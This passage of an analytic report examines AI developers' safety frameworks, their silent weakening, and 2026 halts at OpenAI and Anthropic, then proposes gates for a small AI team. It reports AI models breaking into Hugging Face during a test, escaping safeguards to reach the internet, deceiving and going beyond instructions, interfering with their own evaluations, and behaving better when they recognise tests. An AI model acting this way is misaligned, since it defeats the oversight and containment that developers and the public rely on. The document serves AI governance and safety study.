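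In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

All the gatekeepers are inside OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. Top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

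OpenAI's safety rule leaves room for judgment. The company chooses some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision depends on a judgment of all the evidence. The definition also refers to "many" systems without giving a number.

Other frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice of each of the others. These scores apply only to the written frameworks, and a company can behave better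 or worse than its framework requires.

### What developers changed in their frameworks

A company can also get past a gate by revising it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the 12 frameworks and studied what changed between them. Seven companies had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 records of individual commitments. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

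For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what a test result would lead to. Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would know that a commitment had changed and in which direction.

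Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. xAI published no account of its four revisions. For the other eight revisions, the companies' accounts did not mention 30% of the material changes at all. The figure rises to 64% when it includes changes mentioned too vaguely for readers to identify clearly.

| Company and year of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company told readers |
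|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Not release a model that tests show to be high-risk | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | The change and its direction |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Treat AI research as a risk if it speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Treat it as a risk if it speeds up substantially from historical rates | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
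| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | Nothing |
| xAI, 2026 | Deploy a system only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test | Judge whether each risk is acceptable, with no number | Nothing |

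The 75% covers only changes to existing commitments. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If we include these additions, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another, but leaving out these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass at coding the documents, and Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 records. Further checks relied on Claude models, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, so a check by people or by another company's model would be valuable.

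The coders agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only partly. In a sample of 50 records, two other Claude models coded 52% and 55% of changes as ones readers could not clearly identify, compared with 58% in Zhu's final coding. The finding that companies mostly loosened existing commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64%. That figure also falls to 49% when Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

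Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their promises, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about as often, but to describe the weakenings less clearly. Zhu doesn't infer a motive such as concealment, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keen to describe the new measures they support.

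Weakening a rule can also be the right decision. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience with dangerous models, and they probably chose some early thresholds badly. Meta's new rule arguably makes more sense than its old one, since a dangerous ability may do little harm behind strong safeguards. Zhu had no comparison group, so we can't say whether companies in other industries loosen their safety rules less often.

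### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the required safety procedures. This commitment changed considerably over several revisions, and Zhu gives the wording of the later versions.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
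| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if it could not immediately provide the required safeguards |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Pause the training of sufficiently capable models until it had put a particular security standard in place |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay development as needed if it had a clear lead over competitors, and only while it believed the lead was significant |

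Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler to put in place. That may be sensible if the measures are as good, but it replaced a promise to stop with a promise to find another way to continue. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still included a narrower promise to pause.

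Version 3.0 was a larger change. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable for one company, and that the whole industry would have to address some risks together. This view resembles the earlier argument that one team's pause prevents less harm if its rivals carry on.

The new condition would also let Anthropic continue if it didn't know how far ahead it was, because the company would delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. OpenAI's framework instead requires evidence for relaxing safeguards. OpenAI may relax them if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. A small team would usually know little about its rivals' plans, so if its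 rule has an exception for competition, whether the rule requires evidence to delay or to relax safeguards could decide most cases.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

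On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but let other work continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

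We can separate the effect of a rule from a decision made at the time by asking what an outsider could have predicted from the published framework and the test results. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, tested Astra against it, and treated an uncertain result as a reason to act. An outsider could have predicted some kind of slowdown, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required one.

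OpenAI had to "halt further development" only until it had specified good enough safeguards, which it could do before building them, and it hadn't yet formally decided that Astra was Critical. Someone who had read that phrase would probably have expected OpenAI to stop all work on the model, which is more than the wording required. OpenAI decided in August which work to stop and for how long.

The framework also doesn't explain the two-week pause in training, the broadest halt of the summer, which was a response to an accident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as following the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had paused everything after the break-in and then taken extra time to make sure Astra was safe to launch.

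OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company first wanted to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards in smaller runs. This resembles the second pilot in the decision model. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

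OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, refused 59%. In a simulation based on the break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had published no pass mark for either test. Its framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, so it may have set one privately. An outsider can't tell whether 91.5% met a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI saw the result and decided it was good enough. For the eight-person team, the same distinction separates a go/no-go rule from "we will see how the repeats look".

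OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in the same weeks. In the 2025 version, it had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it announced the revision 11 days after its warning about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

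OpenAI changed its rules after the break-in. Its monitoring had not covered the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this increases the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%.

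OpenAI's announced changes made its controls stricter, which is some evidence against the simple view that developers loosen a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Still, rewriting a rule while applying it makes it hard to judge how much the original rule mattered. Chief executive Sam Altman described a looser standard, writing that OpenAI had always planned to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed such a standard, even if it has done so honestly.

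### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That ability would have made these faults more dangerous.

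Of the 2026 cases, this is the best evidence that a safety gate can stop a release. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already had a process for blocking internal use of Astra and similar models based on an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A similar standard may have applied to releases, but the public reports don't explain what "the bar" was or when OpenAI set it.

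An outsider could not have predicted the cancellation from the published framework. It treats a model's tendency to undermine safeguards, including by deception, as a subject for further research. If a model with High or Critical capabilities shows that tendency, OpenAI must make sure its safeguards can withstand it, but the framework sets no level of deception at which OpenAI must cancel a release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so it lost less by giving up one release than a team with a single model would.

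*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He also announced an experimental waiting period before the company uses new frontier models to help improve later ones.

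Amodei's explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is about the general pace of AI. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps toward rules he wants legislators to adopt. Anthropic seems to have decided on these actions at the time, since Lotz's report doesn't connect them to any threshold in the company's framework.

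When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios. Anthropic may have had good reasons both to continue then and to delay later, but its published framework would have been a poor guide to either choice. The delay also shows that a company can hold back after withdrawing most of its promise to do so, although removing the rule makes it easier for the same managers to change their minds.

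| What the developer held back in 2026 | For how long | What prompted it | Role of a published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | From August 7, with work resuming in stages | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | The rule triggered action, but OpenAI decided how much to stop |
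| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The break-in and the concerns about Astra | Partial |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | No published pass mark |
| OpenAI: training of its most powerful models | Delayed in September | A model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access | None cited |
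| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Until at least January 2027 | General concerns about safety and security | None cited |

Lotz's report is also the source for the September training delay, which again followed an incident. In these cases, discovering that something had gone wrong seems to have influenced developers at least as much as a published threshold did. A small team may not learn of its own incidents in time. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into another company, and a team of eight with no monitoring might not find out about such a break-in until the victim told them.

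The table also includes only halts that companies announced. It would omit cases where a developer quietly decided that a worrying result fell just below its threshold, or loosened the threshold before running the test. It would also omit dangerous projects that a company dropped early because its framework made the outcome obvious. The cases show that developers sometimes hold back even when they lose something by it, but not how often the rules they set for themselves work.

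### Small teams that set public limits

OpenAI and Anthropic are now large companies with several products. To find cases closer to the eight-person team, we can look for developers that were small at the time, had a public early win, set a public limit on what they would do next, and have a known outcome. We need to know the outcome because a promise is evidence of restraint only if the developer kept it when it became inconvenient.

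OpenAI's release of GPT-2 comes close to being a case of a small team reaching a limit it had set in advance. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model that November. OpenAI made the early win, the limit and the outcome public. However, it already had far more than eight employees, and it had not specified in advance what result would keep the full model private.

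The staged release gave people time to look for misuse before each larger version became available. Moving in small steps has a similar advantage in a Phase I trial. But a team that plans to release everything unless somebody finds a problem has set a schedule with pauses, and we can't infer from the outcome whether it would have followed a rule that required it to stop.

Magic, a startup that builds AI for writing software, is closer in size to a small research team. It published an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy in July 2024, so it is one of the 12 developers in Zhu's study. The policy included a clear trigger, a score of 50% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench. Anyone who saw a model's score could have checked whether it had reached the trigger, which isn't true of most thresholds in the larger companies' frameworks.

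Within three weeks, Magic replaced the file without giving it a new version number. The new file compared the trigger with the scores of newer models, measured over a different period. Zhu judged that this did not materially change the commitment, and lists no later version. It isn't clear from the public record whether a Magic model ever reached 50% or, if one did, how the company responded. Magic therefore meets the condition that the limit be public, but not the condition that the outcome be known.

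Anthropic may have shown restraint with its first Claude model. Amodei, its chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because the technology was so new and it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic was much smaller then, and it gave up time in a competitive market. But this is Amodei's own account from years later. Anthropic had not yet published its first framework, so it seems to have held back without a public limit, and the case isn't evidence that a small team will keep to one.

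None of the three meets all four conditions. A looser test would let us count them, but we would be treating a release schedule, an untested promise and an informal delay as the same thing. Requiring a public record also favors developers that want a reputation for caution, because most small teams never announce a limit. If such a team ignores a rule in a shared document, nobody outside will know the rule existed.

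### Laws written for large developers

Current law is unlikely to make the eight-person team publish or follow a framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers.

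The European Union's rules depend more on the model than on the size of the company. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. Lighter duties, such as documenting the model, can apply to smaller general-purpose models that a team puts on the European market.

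If the team spends $500,000 on its large run, and each processor costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would use about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/28 of the European threshold and 1/280 of the Californian one. European regulators can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but a team of this size would be an unusual target.

These thresholds are reasonable if the aim is to regulate the most powerful models without burdening every startup. They are less suited to a small team that gives an existing model tools, autonomy or a wider audience, because those steps may use little computing power. Revenue is also a poor guide to the harm a company's system could do. Even exempt companies may face some extra work, though. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens.

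Under the laws, a large developer's framework is more than a voluntary promise, but the company still decides much of its content. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, record any changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

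Penalizing companies for breaking their own rules could encourage them to write weaker ones. Zhu's figures don't show this happening so far. Before California's law took effect, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterward. But the share of material changes that readers could not clearly identify rose from 60% to 67%. There are too few revisions to tell whether the law affected either figure. Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction, which a small team could also easily do.

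### What data on small teams would show

A handful of cases can't establish whether small AI teams tend to over-extend after an early win. Three teams keeping to their public limits, or three failing to, would be weak evidence of what most teams do. Known cases are also likely to overrepresent failures, because journalists are more likely to hear about a team that caused harm than one that quietly cancelled a training run.

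A funder or cloud computing provider that works with many small teams could collect better evidence. Before the first pilot, each team would record its planned next step, its go/no-go rule and how likely it thinks the method is to scale. The funder or provider would then record all pilot results, any changes to the rule and what the team did next. It would have to include teams that stopped, and track new tools, autonomy and wider access as well as training runs.

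An organization could use these records to test directly for over-extension. If teams that went ahead after an early win put their chance of success at 60% on average but succeeded only 35% of the time, they overestimated what their evidence showed. If their forecasts were accurate but they still started runs that lost money on average, private benefits would be a more likely explanation for the over-extension. Neither comparison would reveal harm to outsiders, so the organization would also need to record safety tests and incidents.

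To find out whether gates change behavior, the organization could randomly assign some teams a rule written with an outsider and let the rest write their own. Suppose 50% of the teams that wrote their own rules went ahead after missing their targets, compared with 30% of the teams whose rules were written with an outsider. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 93 teams in each group to miss their targets. It would have to start with more teams than that, because many would meet their targets.

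## An example set of gates for an eight-person AI team

The eight people in the opening example would have to design their gates from evidence in other fields and their own judgment. Suppose they plan three steps, each of which needs its own gate. They want to train a model ten times larger than their pilots, at a cost of $500,000, then let it work on software for hours without asking permission, and finally offer it to other people.

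The first two gates matter even if the team never releases anything. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing a model just before release does little to prevent earlier theft, misuse by employees, or the model pursuing unintended goals during internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns developers against delaying a release unless they also delay development and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards into similar stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

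| | Gate 1: before training the larger model | Gate 2: before the system acts without approval of each step | Gate 3: before outsiders get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Five new pilots and a forecast of the larger model's dangerous skills | 60 independent runs in an isolated environment | 300 independent runs and a week of attacks by hired testers |
| Futility rule | Stop unless at least four pilots win | Stop unless the system finishes 40 of the 60 tasks unaided | Stop unless ten invited people have agreed to use it for a month |
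| Safety rule | Stop if the forecast reaches a warning score and the safeguards for it don't yet work | Stop after any serious failure | Stop after any serious failure or successful attack |
| Gatekeeper | An outsider who controls the computing budget | The same outsider, who controls the approval setting | The same outsider and a security specialist, each with a veto |
| If evidence is missing | No-go; an unreported pilot counts as a loss | No-go; a run without a full record counts as a serious failure | No-go |
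| How a stopped project may resume | Five new pilots of a changed method, or working safeguards | Find and fix the cause, then pass 90 new runs; one retry only | Fix the cause and repeat every test on the new version; one retry only |

### Before training the larger model

In the five new pilots, the team tunes the standard method as carefully as its own. The team needs four new wins. Its original win doesn't count because the team may have remembered that win and forgotten some failures. If the original win is no evidence at all, the method has a 28% chance of scaling after exactly three new wins, and the large run would lose about $220,000 on average. If the original win counts in full, the chance is 51% and the run would gain about $8,000 on average. So even if requiring a fourth new win is too strict, stopping at three gives up only about $8,000 on average.

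After exactly three wins, the rule allows one more pilot, which has to win. It costs $10,000 and is worth about $130,000 if the first win counts, or $3,500 if it doesn't. These figures depend on the success rates assumed in the decision model, so the gatekeeper should question those rates before the pilots start.

The safety rule is harder to write because the larger model doesn't exist yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. It suggests cheap tests of skills that would help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The developer measures how scores rise with computing power and uses the trend to forecast a larger model's scores. For each test, the team and its gatekeeper could agree on a warning score at which the model might give a criminal real help. If the upper end of the forecast reaches that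 score, the team can't start the run until the relevant safeguards work.

The template's example scores come from 2024 models, and a team starting from a current downloadable model would probably exceed them already. Under the template, a developer that exceeds them must write an argument that its next increase in scale is safe and get a third party to approve the argument. It must also repeat the full evaluation whenever a model has used at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. The large run costs fifty times as much as a pilot, so if compute is roughly proportional to cost, the team should pause for tests after about 8% and 32% of the run, and test again at the end.

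### Before the system acts without approval

At Gate 2, the system works on an isolated computer with invented files and accounts, so its mistakes harm nobody. Before the first run, the team lists what counts as a serious failure, because without a list somebody will be tempted to call an awkward result minor. The list could include leaving the isolated environment, using a password the system wasn't given, changing files unrelated to the task, interfering with monitoring, and claiming to have done work it hasn't.

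AI agents have interfered with their own evaluations, so the system under test must not run the tests, grade them or keep the records. A different model could search the records for problems, but a person should read each one. If each record takes an hour to read and an hour of work costs $100, reading the records from all 60 runs costs $6,000.

The futility rule tests whether autonomy would be useful. If people have to rescue more than a third of the tasks, approving each step may be just as quick. The figure of 40 tasks is a judgment, and a team could reasonably choose 30 or 50.

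### What 60 clean runs can show

A system that fails seriously in a fraction r of its runs has a (1 − r)⁶⁰ chance of getting through 60 independent runs without a serious failure.

| True rate of serious failure | Chance of passing 60 runs | Chance of passing at least once in three fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 55% | 91% |
| 2% | 30% | 65% |
| 5% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

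A pass therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate of serious failure is below about 5%, meaning that the test would catch a system with that rate 95% of the time. It doesn't show that the system is safe, because a system that fails seriously on 2% of tasks still has a 30% chance of passing, and at 50 tasks a day it would fail about once a day. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of the upper limit, which is about 1% for 300 runs and about 0.1% for 3,000.

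Retries weaken the test considerably. If the team changes something after each failure but never finds the real cause, three attempts give the system with a 2% failure rate a 65% chance of passing. The team could allow three attempts and keep the original 5% limit by requiring 80 clean runs each time. The example instead allows one retry of 90 runs, which gives a system that fails 5% of the time about a 6% chance of passing overall. The retry limit has to cover the model and any version trained further from it. Otherwise, the team could get a fresh set of attempts by making a small adjustment.

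The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and that the team notices every failure. If the team runs 12 tasks five times each, and the system always handles a given task the same way, the team has only 12 independent tests, and a clean result limits the failure rate to 22% rather than 5%. If the people reading the records miss one serious failure in five, a system that fails 5% of the time will pass about 9% of the time. A system that recognizes a test and behaves better during it could pass with almost any true failure rate, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

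### Before outsiders get access

Failures after Gate 3 can hurt people outside the team, so the example requires 300 clean runs under normal use. Hired testers separately try to make the system help with a crime, because a determined attacker may easily find a misuse problem that ordinary users never encounter.

Passing this gate lets the team open a hosted version to only ten people. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that developers can't find every defect before a service receives real traffic, partly because test environments never exactly match real ones. If ten people each use the system 20 times a day for 30 days, they produce 6,000 uses. A fault that occurs once in a thousand uses would probably appear about six times, whereas 300 test runs would have a 74% chance of missing it. Before letting in a hundred people, the team has to return to the gate with the month's records. The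 futility rule for that decision could require that six of the ten still use the system.

These ten people should know they are taking part in a test, and they need a way to report problems. Someone on the team has to be able to switch off access at any hour.

Letting people download the model is a separate, irreversible decision. METR's template calls for testers to try what a malicious person with the full model might try, such as training it further to attempt harmful tasks. Before allowing downloads, the team should have testers try to remove the model's safeguards, then run its safety tests on the resulting version.

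### What the gate document contains

The gatekeeper needs more than a list of scores. Developers in other industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. They describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyze this way than aircraft or nuclear plants.

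*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), lists three layers of protection that the document has to address. The first is training, where developers check data and scoring so that the model doesn't learn to cheat, and watch for signs that it recognizes tests. The second is containment, which includes repeated attempts to break out of the test environment and records that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

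Another team member then looks for holes in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report that the people running the training have to answer. Each senior reviewer has a veto. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the document, and it wants a plan for pausing all related training if a new problem could undermine the argument.

For eight people, the document could be about four pages long:

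- the exact version of the model and the step the team wants to take
- what could go wrong, and who would suffer
- all the test results, including failures and unfinished runs
- the protections in training, containment and monitoring, with evidence that each works
- the dissent report and the team's answer
- the name of the person responsible, and the discoveries that would cancel the approval

The dissenter could be whoever did the least work on the experiment. That person knows where it is fragile, which an outsider might take weeks to learn, but isn't independent, so the veto should go to the outsider. A small team would be judging itself if it copied OpenAI, whose reviewers include its own chief scientist and heads of research and safety.

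Fixing the version matters because a team can test one model and use another. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, notes that outsiders can't currently confirm that a developer tested the same system it uses or that its test record is complete. The team can send the gatekeeper a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's files that changes if the files do. The hash should also cover the system's tools and instructions. It doesn't prove that the record is complete, so the gatekeeper should be able to watch some runs or choose a few to repeat.

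OpenAI's guidelines are new, and there is no evidence yet that they reduce accidents. Anyone can also write a persuasive argument for a bad plan, especially if they have worked on the plan for months.

### A waiting period as a gate without a threshold

A gate can do some good even if no one has agreed on what counts as a pass. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer test each new model for a minimum number of days before using it internally for anything else. The wait starts when the developer files a hash of that version with an auditor. Wang would start with ten days and might raise this to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents.

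Wang would let developers continue training during the wait. If the wait also blocked training, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that is already causing harm.

Wang's proposal is for a law on advanced models, with a minimum capability level that would exempt many harmless ones. The eight-person team could still adopt a 14-day wait at Gate 2, during the 60 tests. The 14 days are a judgment, though Anthropic has chosen the same length for its experimental waiting period. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation.

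The advantage of a 14-day wait is that the team's optimism can't shorten it. The wait resembles the planned pauses for deliberation that helped people abandon failing projects in experiments. Thresholds are more open to argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgment calls about blocking models are hard to avoid given the current science of risk assessment, and would rather slow AI in other ways than through rules that rely on safety cases. Lifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag, which only delays the use of new models for AI research, from a freeze, which bars models above a chosen capability level. A lag therefore doesn't need a capability threshold.

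A two-week waiting period is weak on its own because every model eventually passes it, and the team could spend the time doing nothing. It is most useful alongside a safety rule, because it gives people time to notice problems the rule doesn't cover.

Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* requiring developers to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Public use could expose faults that a small group would miss. The eight-person team could apply this idea by letting outsiders use a hosted version that asks permission at every step before anyone lets the system work alone. The team could then pass Gate 3 before Gate 2, but it would have to go through Gate 3 again before giving outsiders the autonomous version. This order would not suit a downloadable model, because the team could not withdraw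 it.

### Making the rules bind

A team can easily break its promises when the computing account is in the founder's name. At Gate 1, the investor could hold the $500,000 in an account from which only the gatekeeper can release money. Limiting the budget can't control the next two steps, so the gatekeeper could hold the password for the setting that turns off step-by-step approval, and later for the account that hosts the public version. These controls would stop an honest team in a hurry, but not a member determined to copy the model to another computer.

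The gatekeeper should have no shares in the team and receive the same fee whether the answer is yes or no. The contract should let the team dismiss the gatekeeper only between gates and with the investor's consent. Gatekeepers can also be slow, so the contract could name a deputy and set a limit of five working days for an answer, after which silence counts as a no.

The team also publishes a dated copy of its rules before the first run. If publishing the text would give rivals too much information, the team can publish a hash of it instead and release the text after the decision. Readers can then confirm that nobody changed the rules, but they can't judge beforehand whether the rules were good.

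The team lists every amendment with the old wording, the new wording, the reason and whether the change makes the rule stricter or looser. Research on AI developers' framework revisions supports keeping both this list and a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, two of which readers could not clearly identify without it. But a redline doesn't show which changes matter. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label, which a published hash would reveal.

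METR's template requires a committee to review and approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect. The team could give this job to its gatekeeper and ban changes between the first test run and the decision. If the tests reveal a danger that the rule doesn't mention, the gatekeeper can stop the project without changing the rule.

The following costs are rough and assume that a working week for all eight people costs $32,000.

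| Measure | Direct cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside gatekeeper who controls money and access | $9,000 for six days' work across three gates | The team loses the final say, and a slow answer could cost up to $32,000 a week |
| Dated publication | $400 for half a day's work | Rivals may learn what the team is planning |
| List of every amendment | $100 for an hour's work per change | The team has to admit in public when it loosens a rule |
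| No amendment once results are in | Nothing if the rule is sound | Correcting a bad rule means five new pilots, or $50,000 and about a month |

The last measure could require the most work. If the team discovers after its pilots that the test contained an error, it has to repair the test, amend the rule and run new pilots, even if everyone agrees about the error. It can't just correct the scores and declare that it has passed. An exception for obvious errors would save work, but a team disappointed with its results would be too willing to classify errors as obvious.

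The team also needs a rule for resuming work after a safety stop. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, says OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for, among other decisions, how quickly the company resumed training and evaluating the same models after partial fixes. In the example, a partial fix is not enough, so the team has to explain the cause to the gatekeeper, show that the fix works on the original fault and then pass new tests. If it can't find the cause, the project stays stopped.

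### Which choices rest on evidence

| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An outsider supplies or applies the rule | Experiments in which executives stopped failing products more readily this way, though none involved AI teams |
| Several small steps instead of one large one | The arithmetic of the 3+3 design in cancer trials, and software engineering practice |
| No-go when evidence is missing | Judgment, with some support from UK trials that continued by default even after missing their targets |
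| Four wins in five pilots | A calculation from success rates that the team has to estimate |
| 60 and 300 clean runs | Calculations, but the limits of 5% and 1% are judgments about how much failure is acceptable |
| Warning scores and the list of serious failures | Judgment, preferably by someone who knows how criminals might use the model |
| A 14-day wait, ten first users and one retry | Judgment |

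The numbers may look more scientific than they are. A different team could change most of those in the last four rows and still have good gates, but it would have less reason to remove the outsider.

### Delay, gaming, false stops and rivals

The pilots take a month, Gate 2 two weeks, the tests for Gate 3 another two weeks, and the trial with ten users a month. That adds up to about 12 weeks, which would cost $384,000 if all eight people sat idle throughout. Most of them can work on something else, so the real cost should be much lower.

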